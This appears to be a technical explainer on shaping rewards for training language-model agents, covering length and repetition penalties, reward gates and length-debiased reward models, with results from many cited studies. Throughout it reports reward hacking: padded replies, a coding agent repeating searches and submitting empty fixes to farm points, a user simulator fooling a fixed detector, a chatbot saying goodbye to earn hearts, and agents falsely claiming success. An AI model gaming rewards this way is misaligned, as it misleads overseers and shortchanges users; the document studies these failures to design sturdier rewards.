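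Suppose a scorer adds $s$ points for each word of padding, and the penalty subtracts $\lambda$ points per word. Adding $n$ words of padding then changes the reward by $(s-\lambda)\,n$, which is negative only when $\lambda$ is larger than $s$.

Among the four replies to the person with a job interview, the 120-word reply C repeated the advice in the 40-word reply A and scored one point more, or 0.0125 points per extra word. The length penalty must exceed that rate for training to favor A. With a penalty of 0.01 points per word, A would score 0.6 and C would score 0.8, so training would still favor the padding. With a penalty of 0.015, A would score 0.4 and C would score 0.2.

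Raising $\lambda$ can have an abrupt effect if the algorithm divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Just below the threshold, padding still earns slightly more reward, and the division magnifies that difference, so the penalty may achieve almost nothing. Just above the threshold, the same division produces strong pressure to be brief.

The price also has an upper limit. If useful detail adds $u$ points per word on top of what the scorer pays for any word, the policy will keep the detail only if

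$$s < \lambda < s + u$$

A per-word length penalty has to be larger than the reward per word for padding and smaller than the reward per word for useful detail, and both limits depend on the prompt. For a question about a hospital bill, each word of padding might add 0.0125 to the reward and each word of useful detail 0.02. For a recipe question, the figures might be 0.002 and 0.008. No single penalty works for both, because 0.015 would also remove useful steps from the recipe, while 0.005 would leave padding in the hospital bill answer. This may be part of why Singhal and colleagues' direct length penalty failed on all three of their datasets.

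Experiments in mathematics show that a fixed length limit can affect some questions more than others. In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a cap on response length and counted any response over the cap as wrong. They tested the model on four exams, including MATH500 and the much harder AIME.

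| Cap during training | Average tokens, all four exams | MATH500 accuracy | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10,177 | 83.9% | 28.9% |
| 8,192 tokens | 2,915 | 81.8% | 24.8% |
| 6,144 tokens | 2,009 | 80.9% | 20.2% |
| 4,096 tokens | 1,646 | 77.7% | 19.2% |

With the tightest cap, the model lost about a third of its correct answers on AIME but only 7% on MATH500. More than 75% of responses to AIME questions exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% for MATH500, so the same cap mostly affected the questions that needed long answers. The loosest cap still worked well on average, removing 71% of the tokens while lowering accuracy by 1.6 points.

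A multiplicative penalty has a similar condition, but it compares proportions. Padding lowers the final reward when it reduces the multiplier by a larger factor than it raises the score. If a paragraph of filler raises the score from 0.5 to 0.6, a gain of 20%, the multiplier has to fall by more than a sixth for the final reward to drop. The penalty therefore works the same way whatever the scorer's scale, though one multiplier still can't fit every prompt.

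### A length multiplier for negotiating agents

Wang and colleagues, who also wrote the checklist of suspicious phrases for negotiations, ran the fullest test of such a penalty in dialogue. They used SOTOPIA, a benchmark in which two agents with private goals talk for up to 20 turns. In one task, a buyer wants an antique table for $30 and the seller's minimum is $58.60. In others, the agents must cooperate, or two strangers must find out whether they have a friend in common. There are 450 tasks, plus a hard set of 70, and GPT-4o scores each agent from 0 to 10 on how well it reached its goal.

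In early training runs, the agents wrote long answers without any improvement in strategy. Long answers are also expensive in conversation because each one stays in the history that the model must read on every later turn. Wang and colleagues responded by multiplying the goal reward by

$$m = \frac{\mathrm{clip}\big(-\alpha(\ell - T),\,-1,\,1\big)+1}{2}$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the answer in tokens, $T$ is a target length and $\alpha$ controls how quickly the multiplier falls. The clip function replaces anything below −1 with −1 and anything above 1 with 1. They set $T$ to 250 and $\alpha$ to 1/75, and counted only the words meant for the partner, leaving out the agent's private reasoning.

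The goal reward ranges from 0 to 1. A judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rates progress toward the goal before and after each answer. An answer that leaves progress unchanged scores 0.5, and one that completes the goal scores 1. If progress rises from 6 to 8 out of 10, the answer has closed half the remaining distance and scores 0.75.

| Length of answer | Multiplier | Reward if no progress | Reward if goal completed |
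|---|---|---|---|
| 175 tokens or fewer | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 250 tokens | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 300 tokens | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 325 tokens or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The "target" of 250 tokens is misleading, because an answer of that length that completes the goal earns no more than a short answer that achieves nothing. The penalty starts at 175 tokens and rises steeply. A 175-token answer that closes half of the remaining distance to the goal earns 0.75, and a 200-token answer must close 80% of it to earn the same.

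The length term does not penalize very short answers, although Wang and colleagues describe it as penalizing deviations from the target. A five-token answer, for example, keeps its full reward. The goal reward provides some deterrent, since an answer too short to persuade anyone makes no progress toward the goal, but this deterrent is weaker once the agent has reached its goal.

To test the term, they trained agents with and without it, using both standard GRPO and their own variant, adaptive mode policy optimization (AMPO). AMPO also compares four styles of reasoning, from answering at once to simulating several strategies, and favors the shorter style when rewards tie. The table gives the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model talking to a copy of itself.

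| Training | Goal score, all tasks | Goal score, hard tasks | Tokens per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMPO with length term | 8.95 | 7.85 | 647 |
| AMPO without it | 8.64 | 7.56 | 1,617 |
| GRPO with length term | 8.87 | 7.44 | 905 |
| GRPO without it | 8.59 | 7.56 | 1,705 |

AMPO scored higher on hard tasks with the term than without it, and used 60% fewer tokens. The paper gives the score without the term as 7.46 in its text and 7.56 in its table, but AMPO did better with the term by either figure. Under GRPO, however, the hard-task score rose from 7.44 to 7.56 when the team removed the term. Average scores across SOTOPIA's seven measures, which include relationships and keeping secrets, hardly changed in any of these comparisons.

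The evidence that the extra length was useless is stronger than the evidence that it was harmful. The token counts appear to include private reasoning, so they don't show how much longer the answers became. Some of the lost points may also come from responses that hit a length limit (2,048 tokens during training) rather than from worse negotiation.

Wang and colleagues also varied the two settings.

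| Target and $\alpha$ | Penalty starts at | Reward reaches zero at | Tokens per turn | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250, 1/75 | 175 tokens | 325 tokens | 647 | 7.85 |
| 250, 1/100 | 150 tokens | 350 tokens | 606 | 7.91 |
| 200, 1/75 | 125 tokens | 275 tokens | 566 | 8.00 |

Goal scores barely depended on the settings, which is reassuring if they must be chosen without much testing. A smaller $\alpha$ spreads the fall over a wider range, so the penalty starts earlier. This may explain why the agent used fewer tokens in the second row, even though a smaller $\alpha$ would seem to make the penalty gentler. Across the three settings, the agent used fewer tokens the earlier the penalty started.

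Annotators in the blind human evaluation preferred the AMPO agent, and any two of them agreed on the winner 73% of the time on average. This supports the method as a whole but doesn't isolate the effect of the length penalty, because the GRPO agent had the same penalty and the other two agents learned by imitation. A blind comparison of the agents in the first two rows of the ablation would isolate that effect.

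### When the penalty makes replies too short

A length penalty is itself part of the proxy reward, so a policy can exploit it by writing too little. Penalties that compare replies within a group are especially prone to this. The developers of Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model, gave correct responses an extra reward of

$$0.5 - \frac{\ell - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

where $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. Responses of 200, 600 and 1,000 tokens receive 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Responses of 20, 21 and 22 tokens receive exactly the same rewards. The formula has no length at which a response is short enough, so the pressure to shorten continues until the responses start to fail.

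Liu and colleagues report that models exploit group-based rewards by giving answers that are too short, particularly to simple questions, for which the sampled answers are often all correct. They showed this with a method called Efficient Reasoning, which compares the length of each correct response with the group's average. Early in training, accuracy fell while the total reward rose.

Their own method, LASER, replaces the sliding scale with a step. A correct answer earns 1 point, plus 0.5 if it is no longer than a target length. A wrong answer earns −0.5 whatever its length. Once every correct answer to a question is within the target, they all earn 1.5, and the reward no longer favors shorter ones. A long correct answer still earns much more than a short wrong one, which wasn't true under the hard cap.

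A fixed target still treats easy and hard questions alike, so the team added an adaptive version, LASER-D. It sorts questions into easy, medium and hard by the fraction of sampled answers that are correct, with boundaries at one third and two thirds, and gives each category its own target. At regular intervals, such as every 20 training steps, the program samples answers to a small set of monitoring questions and resets the targets.

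To set the length limits, the method estimates how many complete, correct answers would fit within a given limit. The estimate is the share of all answers that fit, multiplied by the minimum number of correct answers for that difficulty category. With eight samples per question, the minimum is six for easy questions, three for medium and one for hard. If half of the answers fit, the estimate is three for an easy question but only 0.5 for a hard one, so a hard question needs a looser limit to leave the same number of correct answers to learn from.

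On AIME, LASER-D and a close variant raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 6.1 points while cutting tokens by 63%. The caps in the earlier table lowered accuracy on the same exam. A better-shaped penalty can evidently avoid much of the trade-off between length and quality, at least where a program can check the answers.

This kind of adaptation is harder in conversation, because a reply is seldom simply right or wrong. Wang and colleagues adapted two methods from mathematics to SOTOPIA by counting a goal score of 9 or more as a success. They tested both on a Qwen and a Llama model, starting each O1-Pruner agent from an agent trained by imitation.

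| Training | Qwen: hard tasks | Qwen: tokens | Llama: hard tasks | Llama: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 7.44 | 905 | 7.59 | 865 |
| O1-Pruner | 6.91 | 280 | 7.49 | 162 |
| DeGRPO | 7.04 | 1,150 | 7.64 | 1,121 |
| AMPO | 7.85 | 647 | 8.06 | 581 |

O1-Pruner, which combines a reward for shorter responses with a penalty for lost accuracy, produced the shortest turns. The Qwen agent ended below its starting score of 7.14, while the Llama agent rose from 7.21. DeGRPO rewards shorter reasoning only when the agent succeeds, and its agents used more tokens than those trained with GRPO. Wang and colleagues attribute the weak results to defining success as yes or no, which gives most replies no extra guidance on length. Both methods mainly shorten private reasoning, so the Qwen agent's lower score may reflect less thinking rather than curt answers.

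Another way to prevent excessive brevity is to charge for it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained models to write the next message that a particular person would send. Each training example contains the person's real message, which supplies a length to aim for. Let $\rho$ be the length of the model's message divided by the length of the real one. In their chat experiments, the penalty is

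$$\min\left(0.4\,\max\!\left(\frac{0.6-\rho}{0.6},\,0\right) + 0.2\,\max\!\left(\frac{\rho-1.4}{1.4},\,0\right),\; 0.4\right)$$

If the real message has 50 tokens, a message of 30 to 70 tokens has no penalty. A 15-token message is half the lower limit and loses 0.2, while a 105-token message exceeds the upper limit by half and loses 0.1. The formula therefore penalizes a shortfall twice as heavily as an excess of the same proportion. The cap on the penalty leaves a small loophole, since a message longer than 210 tokens loses nothing more for extra length.

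This penalty adjusts to each prompt without anyone estimating its difficulty. It works because the training data contain a real answer to every prompt. A chatbot in a new conversation has no such answer for reference, and people's messages to a chatbot would be a poor guide to how long its replies should be.

### Penalties for repeating an answer

Repetition needs its own measure, since an agent can repeat itself in short replies as well as long ones. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied repetition mainly in mathematics, where a program can tell whether two answers are the same. After each wrong answer, the model received only a short message such as "try again". When a model trained on single turns failed five times in a row, it gave the same answer all five times in about 70% of cases.

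Ordinary reinforcement learning had made other models more repetitive too. The share of distinct answers fell from 78.0% to 65.7% for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, and from 38.0% to 15.4% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO. Training concentrates probability on a few answers. If a policy ignores the feedback and samples its answers independently, the chance that two answers match is at least $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the answers in nats. That minimum rises from 14% at an entropy of 2 to 61% at an entropy of 0.5.

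The team's remedy was to let the model make several attempts during training and to subtract

$$\lambda\left(1-\frac{E}{T}\right)$$

from the reward for the whole conversation. Here $T$ is the number of turns and $E$ is the number of different answers. A model that answers 12, 12, 15, 12 and 15 has given two different answers in five turns and loses $0.6\lambda$. Five identical answers cost $0.8\lambda$, and five different ones cost nothing.

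The reward for success also shrinks with each turn, which penalizes longer conversations. In one version, it halves each turn, so solving the problem on the first turn earns 0.5 and solving it on the third earns 0.125. This version took about 10% fewer attempts than a constant reward or a linear decline, with similar success rates.

The two penalties can conflict. If $\lambda$ were 0.5, a model that repeated one wrong answer and then solved the problem on the third turn would earn $0.125 - 0.5/3$, or about −0.04, while a model that gave five different wrong answers would earn 0. The repetition penalty has to be small compared with the reward for a late success, or the policy will learn to favor varied answers over correct ones.

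During training, the share of non-repeated answers rose from 80% to more than 90%. This rise can't be attributed to the repetition penalty alone, because training over several turns already discourages repetition. An answer that failed once will fail again, and repeating it wastes a turn, which lowers the reward for any later success. A run with the same feedback but no repetition penalty would separate the two effects.

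In open conversation, an agent could easily evade the count of different answers by paraphrasing. "I'm sorry to hear that" and "Sorry you're going through this" are different strings with the same content. The similarity between numerical representations that Li, Monroe and colleagues used could catch the paraphrase. Neither measure detects a phrase that an agent uses once in every conversation, because both compare turns only within a single conversation. They also don't distinguish appropriate repetition from inappropriate repetition. The feedback in these experiments came only after wrong answers, but a tutor whose student disputes a correct answer should give the same answer again.

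### Leaving the penalty to the simulator or judge

A developer can penalize length and repetition without a formula by instructing the user simulator to react badly to them. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2026) does this for emotionally difficult conversations, such as comforting someone who has lost a job or refusing an angry customer. Qwen3-Max plays the user and, after each of the agent's replies, updates two scores from 0 to 100, one for negative emotion and one for the state of the relationship. Training rewards the agent for improving these scores.

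The simulator has instructions to mark down over-long replies, lecturing and generic AI phrasing, and to make a repeated strategy lose its effect after the second or third use. Such instructions can cover faults that are hard to count, though a developer still has to name them in advance unless another model writes new penalties during training.

In one scenario, a customer demands a refund 35 days after a purchase, past the 14-day limit. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen agent restated the policy in almost the same words at every turn. The simulator flagged the repetition, and the customer ended up angrier. The trained agent asked what was wrong with the product, and the customer then accepted its offer to log a request for the missing feature and apply a credit for the wasted time.

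Training raised this agent's score across the benchmark from −22.4 to +22.4, where 0 means the user's state hasn't changed and 100 is a realistic good outcome. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro playing the user, the score rose from −23.7 to +16.6, so the gains don't depend entirely on one simulator.

Training also changed reply lengths. The untrained agent's replies grew steadily from 78 characters on the first turn to 161 on the eighth. After 180 training steps, they started at 103, peaked at 122 on the third turn and fell to 109 by the eighth. Zhu and colleagues note that the reward contained no explicit length objective. But the simulator was instructed to penalize over-long replies and its reactions determined the reward, so length could still affect the result. The researchers didn't test the agent without that instruction, so its contribution is unknown.

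A simulator that discounts repeated strategies could also teach an agent to give in. An agent refusing a refund for the fourth time has few new ways to say no, and conceding would end the repetition. The credit in the refund example fitted the company's policy, according to the paper, but a developer should still check separately that an agent trained this way keeps to its limits. People's ranking of 15 models on the benchmark had a correlation of 0.82 with the simulator's, but the trained agents weren't among those models.

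An LLM judge can receive similar instructions. In the experiments with simulated people, Wang and colleagues had a judge compare the model's message with the real one and decide which the person had more likely written. One criterion was "communication style and length", assessed against the person's past messages. Models had also produced messages that the judge rated as more human than the real ones, so the team capped the reward at a score of 5 out of 7.

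In Wang and colleagues' tests on Reddit discussions, GPT-5 wrote long, heavily qualified comments. A judge that measured overlap with the real comment gave them high scores, probably because they covered more of its points. A judge that had to identify which comment the person had written gave them low scores. Judging style can therefore remove the preference for length that judging content creates. But Wang and colleagues also used their explicit length penalty throughout training, so their models' success doesn't show whether the judge's instructions alone would have controlled length.

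## Gates: paying for one thing only if another is achieved

A penalty has a price, and a policy will pay it if the penalized behavior earns more elsewhere. A gate takes away that option. It is a rule that pays one part of the reward only if another part reaches a threshold:

$$R = r_{\text{main}} + g\, r_{\text{extra}}, \qquad g = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r_{\text{main}} \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

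While the gate is closed, the extra reward adds nothing, however large it is. A multiplicative penalty becomes a gate when its multiplier reaches zero, as the multiplier for negotiating agents did at 325 tokens.

In the earlier example, an agent that only kept talking earned 1.0 and one that tried to help earned 0.45. Suppose the rewards for individual turns count only if the conversation solves the user's problem. The helpful agent succeeds 20% of the time and earns 1.25 when it does, so its average is 0.25. The agent that only keeps talking never succeeds, so it earns 0.

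The gate doesn't stop a successful agent from stretching its conversations. A success after 20 turns still earns 2.0, so an agent that always talked for 20 turns would need to succeed only 12.5% of the time to match the helpful agent's reward. In video experiments by He and colleagues, extra turns were rewarded only if the answer was correct, and training still collapsed.

### A threshold on the outcome

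The most detailed test of a gate over many turns comes from coding agents. In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to fix bugs in software projects. The agent has up to 15 turns to run commands, edit files and search the web, and it ends the task by submitting its changes. The outcome determines the main reward.

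| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Never submits | −2 |
| Submits without having changed anything | −1 |
| Submits changes that fail the tests | 0 |
| Submits changes that pass the tests | 10 |

Each turn can also earn up to 0.4 points: 0.1 for a correctly formatted tool call, 0.1 if the call runs without error, and up to 0.2 for the choice of tool. Over 15 turns, that comes to 6 points, so an agent that never submits can finish with 4. An agent that submits a failed fix on turn five gets at most 2, because submitting ends the task. If the agent can't fix the bug, it earns more by using up its turns than by submitting early.

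When the team simply added these rewards together, the agent learned to search the project's files again and again until its turns ran out, in one case looking for a file whose location the bug report had already given. The total reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell.

The team's remedy, Gated Reward Accumulation, ranks the rewards by priority. If a reward misses its threshold, every reward ranked below it becomes zero. The outcome ranks highest, with a threshold of 0, so the turn rewards count only if the agent submits actual changes, whether or not they pass the tests. Within a turn, a tool call that the program can't parse earns nothing for the choice of tool. (The paper's equation would also close the gate at exactly 0, but its description of the thresholds implies the rule given here.)

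The table shows how often the agent submitted on the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified, and how often it had changed the code before submitting.

| Training steps | Added: submitted | Added: changed code | Gated: submitted | Gated: changed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.6% | 19.6% | 47.6% | 19.6% |
| 25 | 19.4% | 6.6% | 67.0% | 23.8% |
| 50 | 12.4% | 4.6% | 79.0% | 22.2% |
| 75 | 9.0% | 4.0% | 93.8% | 22.4% |
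| 100 | 1.4% | 0.2% | 80.6% | 17.2% |

The gate prevented the collapse, but the share of bugs solved stayed at 0.2%, or one in 500, throughout the gated run. At step 75 the agent submitted in 93.8% of attempts but had changed the code in only 22.4%, so most submissions were empty. An empty submission scores −1 and no submission scores −2, so the outcome reward alone was enough to teach the agent to submit without changing the code. On 50 Linux kernel crashes, the gated agent changed the code in 42% of attempts at step 75, up from 12%, but solved none of them.

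Sun and colleagues also varied the threshold. With a threshold of −2, the gate was always open, and both submissions and code changes fell to zero after 75 steps. With a threshold of 10, the gate opened only when the tests passed, which almost never happened, so the agent learned almost entirely from the outcome reward. It still improved, but more slowly than with a threshold of −1, which requires only a submission. The turn rewards helped somewhat, but removing them would probably also have prevented the collapse.

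### The lowest of several scores

A developer with several requirements can pay the policy the lowest of its scores, so that a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another. Kuaishou GameMind Lab's *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward of this kind for models that play characters in games. After imitation training, the models' replies tended to get too long late in a conversation. They also sometimes broke formatting rules or copied earlier lines. The lab then trained them with

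$$r = \min(r_{\text{format}},\, r_{\text{length}},\, r_{\text{diversity}})$$

where each score is 0 or 1. The format score checks, among other things, that the reply marks actions such as gestures correctly. The length score requires between 1 and 100 characters of text outside those actions. The diversity score is 0 if any sentence in the reply is too similar to any sentence in the character's earlier replies. To compare two sentences, a program lists every pair of adjacent characters in each and computes

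$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of pairs. The limit is 0.4.

Suppose a character has already said "I'm sorry to hear that". The sentence "So sorry to hear that" shares 14 of 18 pairs with it, a similarity of 0.78, so a reply containing the new sentence gets no reward. "Sorry you're going through this" shares 5 of 36, a similarity of 0.14, and passes. Like the penalty for repeated answers, the rule misses paraphrases and lines reused in different conversations.

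Taking the minimum is the same as multiplying when every score is 0 or 1, but not when scores are graded. Three scores of 0.8 have a minimum of 0.8 but a product of 0.51. *SAIL-RL* (2025), which trains models to answer questions about images, multiplies its scores for the same reason that Kuaishou takes the minimum. If the scores were added, a model could make up for poor reasoning with points for a correct answer.

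The figures below show how the results of Kuaishou's 8-billion-parameter model changed on characters from the game world it was trained for. Each figure is out of 100 and is an average of five runs.

| Measure | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 77.3 | 100.0 |
| Diversity | 88.1 | 98.0 |
| Language quality | 97.6 | 98.8 |
| Consistency with character | 90.9 | 90.6 |
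| Memory of earlier facts | 75.0 | 68.8 |

The two large gains are on tests that nearly repeat the training rules. The diversity test uses the same similarity formula and the same 0.4 limit, with partial credit up to 0.6. The length test also checks for a fixed range, which for Chinese text is 15 to 150 characters instead of 1 to 100. These gains show that the policy learned the rules, but the tests aren't independent measures of quality. The other three rows are better evidence, and they suggest that the gate removed long and repetitive replies without improving the character much.

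The drop in the memory score may be noise, since the standard deviation after reinforcement learning was 14 points. But the score fell in three of the four comparisons that Kuaishou GameMind Lab reports across two model sizes and two sets of characters. A rule against repeating earlier sentences could lower memory scores, because a character sometimes has to repeat a fact to show that it remembers it. The lab acknowledges that nothing in the reward measures whether a character is interesting.

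### A quality check that multiplies everything else

A gate can also stand in front of the whole reward. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, used one to train a user simulator, so here the policy plays the human. It receives a description of what the user wants and has up to five messages in which to convey it to an AI assistant. The reward for a conversation is

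$$r = q\,(c + n + t)$$

Coverage, $c$, is the share of the user's requirements that the messages mention, according to an LLM judge. Naturalness, $n$, is 1 if a small model trained to recognize simulated users classifies the messages as a real person's, and 0 otherwise. The term $t$ adds 0.2 if the simulator ends the conversation after covering every requirement and subtracts 0.2 if it ends the conversation too soon. The gate, $q$, is 1 only if the simulator never copies its description word for word, repeats an earlier message word for word, or takes on the assistant's role. A natural conversation that covers three of four requirements and never formally ends scores 1.75, or 0 if one message repeats another word for word.

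Coverage alone would be easy to hack. Real users convey 56% of their requirements in their first message on average, but the simulator could put all of them there. The naturalness score discourages this. The simulator could also reword its description point by point, so the judge works from a fuller version that the simulator is never given. For example, the simulator's description might include only the user's wish to plan a trip, while the judge's version adds dates, a budget and a dislike of flying. Rewording the description then earns little reward, and the simulator has to come up with plausible details.

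The team counted a conversation as valid if it passed the quality check, ended properly, covered at least 80% of the requirements and fooled at least one of three detectors.

| Training | Valid conversations |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 27.8% |
| Full reward | 46.2% |
| Without naturalness | 20.7% |
| Without coverage and the ending term | 19.0% |
| Without the ending term | 18.1% |
| Full reward, but never retraining the naturalness model | 7.8% |

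Removing any of these parts left the simulator worse than it was before reinforcement learning. In the last row, the policy exploited the fixed naturalness model. In the team's early experiments, this took 75 steps, during which the simulator's messages became much longer and its conversations shorter. Yet 95.8% of that simulator's conversations passed the quality check, more than under the full reward. Once a gate's condition is met, the gate does not prevent hacking of the rewards that depend on it.

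Gul and colleagues didn't train a version without the quality gate, so the gate's contribution is unknown. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) does make such a comparison, for agents that produce office documents. A simulated user scored the text of each document, so an agent could save plain text under a Word file name and still get partial credit. The gate multiplied the score by 0 if the file was missing or invalid. The training reward rose steadily with this gate and collapsed after step 40 without it. This is good evidence that the gate stabilized training, though a rising training reward doesn't establish that the documents got better.

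### When the gate seldom opens

When a policy rarely succeeds at the task a gate requires, most groups of conversations contain no success. Every conversation in those groups receives zero extra reward, so comparing them can't favor good habits. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book on failed and repaired training runs, warns that a gate on a task the policy nearly always fails recreates the lack of reward that extra rewards were supposed to fix. Verma suggests training by imitation first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier tasks.

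Rewards become rarer when a gate has several conditions. If replies pass each of three independent checks half the time, only 12.5% of them earn the reward. Kuaishou largely avoided this problem because its model already obeyed each rule in many of its replies before reinforcement learning began. Sun and colleagues avoided it by setting the threshold at a failed fix instead of a successful one.

A gate can also withhold reward from good conversations. Only 87.9% of real users' conversations passed Gul and colleagues' quality check, so their gate would have given no reward to about one in eight. A small penalty for the same faults would have done less damage when the check was wrong.

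### Hard and soft gates

A soft gate opens gradually, which reduces the number of replies that earn nothing. Verma used one for an agent that answers questions by searching. With all rewards added together, including one for basing the answer on the retrieved text, the training score rose to about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma then changed the reward to

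$$R = f + f\,\sigma(f)\,a$$

where $f$ is the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1, $\sigma$ is the function from the Bradley–Terry formula, and $a$ combines the rewards and penalties for search behavior. The multiplier on $a$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-right one and 0.73 for a perfect one.

Verma argues that a hard gate would make training unstable and give no guidance when an answer is almost right. But $f$ already gives partial credit, so a hard gate in this formula would still reward a better answer. The soft gate adds some encouragement to search well even when the answer is not yet fully correct. Verma reports that training without the gate did not collapse but led to worse performance.

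Because $a$ includes penalties, the gate also removes them when the answer is wrong, so a failing agent receives no penalty even for dozens of pointless searches. Similarly, if a dialogue developer gated a length penalty on success, failed replies of any length would go unpenalized.

*H$^2$R* (2026) rewards a model for its reasoning steps only if its final answer is correct. In mathematics, accuracy was 45.65% with this hard gate, 41.30% with a soft gate and 39.13% with no gate. These percentages correspond to 21, 19 and 18 correct answers out of 46, so the hard gate's lead may be only two or three questions.

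Abrupt thresholds do more harm when the gate switches on a penalty instead of a bonus. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained chat models with a length penalty that applied only to replies above a certain reward. At every threshold they tried, the reward ended up lower than with ordinary GRPO, and replies became shorter than before training. Suppose a penalty of 0.2 starts at a reward of 0.6. A reply that scores 0.59 keeps its full reward, but one that scores 0.61 drops to 0.41, so the policy can lose reward by improving a reply. A gate that releases a bonus avoids this problem because crossing the threshold always raises the reward. However, a tiny difference between two reward-model scores can still decide whether a reply receives the whole bonus.

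Li and colleagues recommend multiplying the reward by

$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the reply and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length in its group. Length then matters little for a reply whose reward is near zero and more for a good one, with no threshold in between. On the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model produced these results:

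| Training | Score | Tokens per reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 1,171 |
| GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 |
| GRPO with multiplier | 92.8 | 1,178 |

This is some of the best evidence for any length control in chat, since quality rose while length barely changed. The multiplier was very weak. With $\alpha$ at 0.00133, doubling a reply's length from the group average lowers its reward by only about 0.13%. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which probably magnified that difference whenever the replies in a group scored nearly alike.

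### When the gate becomes the target

A policy can gain more reward by opening a gate than by improving what is scored once the gate is open, so training can favor the easiest way to open it. In the coding experiment, adding a blank line to any file would have counted as a change and released up to 6 points. The gated agent made little use of this on SWE-bench Verified, where the share of attempts with changed code hardly rose, but that might change with a stronger agent or a longer run.

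In dialogue, the gate often depends on a judgment that the policy can influence. If a customer service agent earns a bonus for politeness only when the simulated customer considers the problem solved, the agent could open the gate by falsely claiming success, as described earlier. A program that checks the company's records for a refund is much harder to mislead. But a counselling session leaves no such record, and a developer who uses an LLM judge as the gate has to test the judge against false claims of success.

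Han and colleagues proposed, as future work, a gate for Meta's chatbot, which had begun saying goodbye to get hearts. The gate would count predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, instead of adding the two with fixed weights. A farewell to someone who has just said hello should score as unhelpful, so its predicted hearts would not count.

Their training setup would have to change first, because a gate needs both scores for the same reply and they trained helpfulness and hearts as separate tasks on different sets of prompts. They already sampled four replies per prompt and trained on the best, so the program could keep the replies that are helpful enough and pick the one with the most predicted hearts.

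The helpfulness threshold would be hard to choose. Setting it too low would let some goodbyes through, but setting it too high could shut out casual chat and companionship, where hearts are most informative and a helpfulness score may not mean much. The repeated goodbyes were also most common when the user's message was unclear or contained no request, and a helpfulness model has little basis for giving a goodbye a low score in those cases.

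## Correcting or replacing the reward model

A length penalty does not change the reward model, which still rewards padding. The penalty is meant to offset that extra reward, but the right amount is hard to set because it varies from prompt to prompt and too large a penalty also removes useful detail. A reward model that did not reward padding would need no penalty, which is a strong argument for repairing the reward model instead.

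The right penalty also changes during training. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) note in *ODIN* that the relation between reward and length depends on the replies the policy is currently writing, which keep changing. They searched widely for settings that would stop Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, from gaining reward through length. A stronger KL penalty kept replies short but made them worse. Capping the reward helped only with a well-chosen cap. Tighter limits on each update also helped, but showed no clear pattern when combined with a reward cap. They found no simple rule for choosing all these settings together.

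To compare so many policies, the team had GPT-4 judge each one's replies against those of the original Vicuna:

$$\text{win score} = 50 + 100\,\frac{n_{\text{win}} - n_{\text{lose}}}{n}$$

They plotted this score against average reply length and kept each method's best score at each length. Because GPT-4 tends to favor long replies, a method counts as better only if it scores higher at the same length. From 210 tokens upward, a repaired reward model beat the ordinary one under both algorithms they tried, even though the ordinary runs had length penalties, reward caps and more compute.

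### Splitting length from quality

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, had already tried a repair with two reward models. They trained a main model with 7 billion parameters alongside a small one with 560 million, and multiplied the outputs:

$$\hat r(x,y) \propto r_{\text{main}}(x,y)\; r_{\text{small}}(x,y)$$

Training fits the product of the two models' outputs to the annotators' choices, so the main model barely improves the fit by learning what the small one already explains. To steer the small model toward length, the team gave it a higher learning rate and added random noise to its input, which obscures the meaning of the words but doesn't change their number. They then discarded the small model and used only the main one as the reward.

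The second model has to stay small. In a test of several sizes, a version with 560 million parameters matched the annotators' choice 56.4% of the time, about as often as always picking the longer reply would on this kind of data. A version with 7.1 billion parameters matched it 66.7% of the time, so it had evidently learned about content as well as length. Training would then put less pressure on the main model to learn about content.

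In one experiment, ordinary training lengthened a model's replies by 34%, while training with the corrected reward model lengthened them by 14%. Human annotators compared the two policies directly, and the second had a win rate of 57.5%, counting ties as half a win. But the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.18 to 0.14 in this experiment, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not eliminate the length bias.

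*ODIN* uses one reward model with two outputs, a quality score $r^Q$ and a length score $r^L$. Their sum has to predict the annotators' choices:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r^Q(x,y^+) + r^L(x,y^+) - r^Q(x,y^-) - r^L(x,y^-)\big)$$

A second term in the training loss pushes length out of one score and into the other:

$$\big|\rho(r^Q,\ell)\big| - \rho(r^L,\ell)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of replies and $\ell$ is a reply's length in tokens. A third term keeps the two outputs from relying on the same internal features. After training, the team discards the length score.

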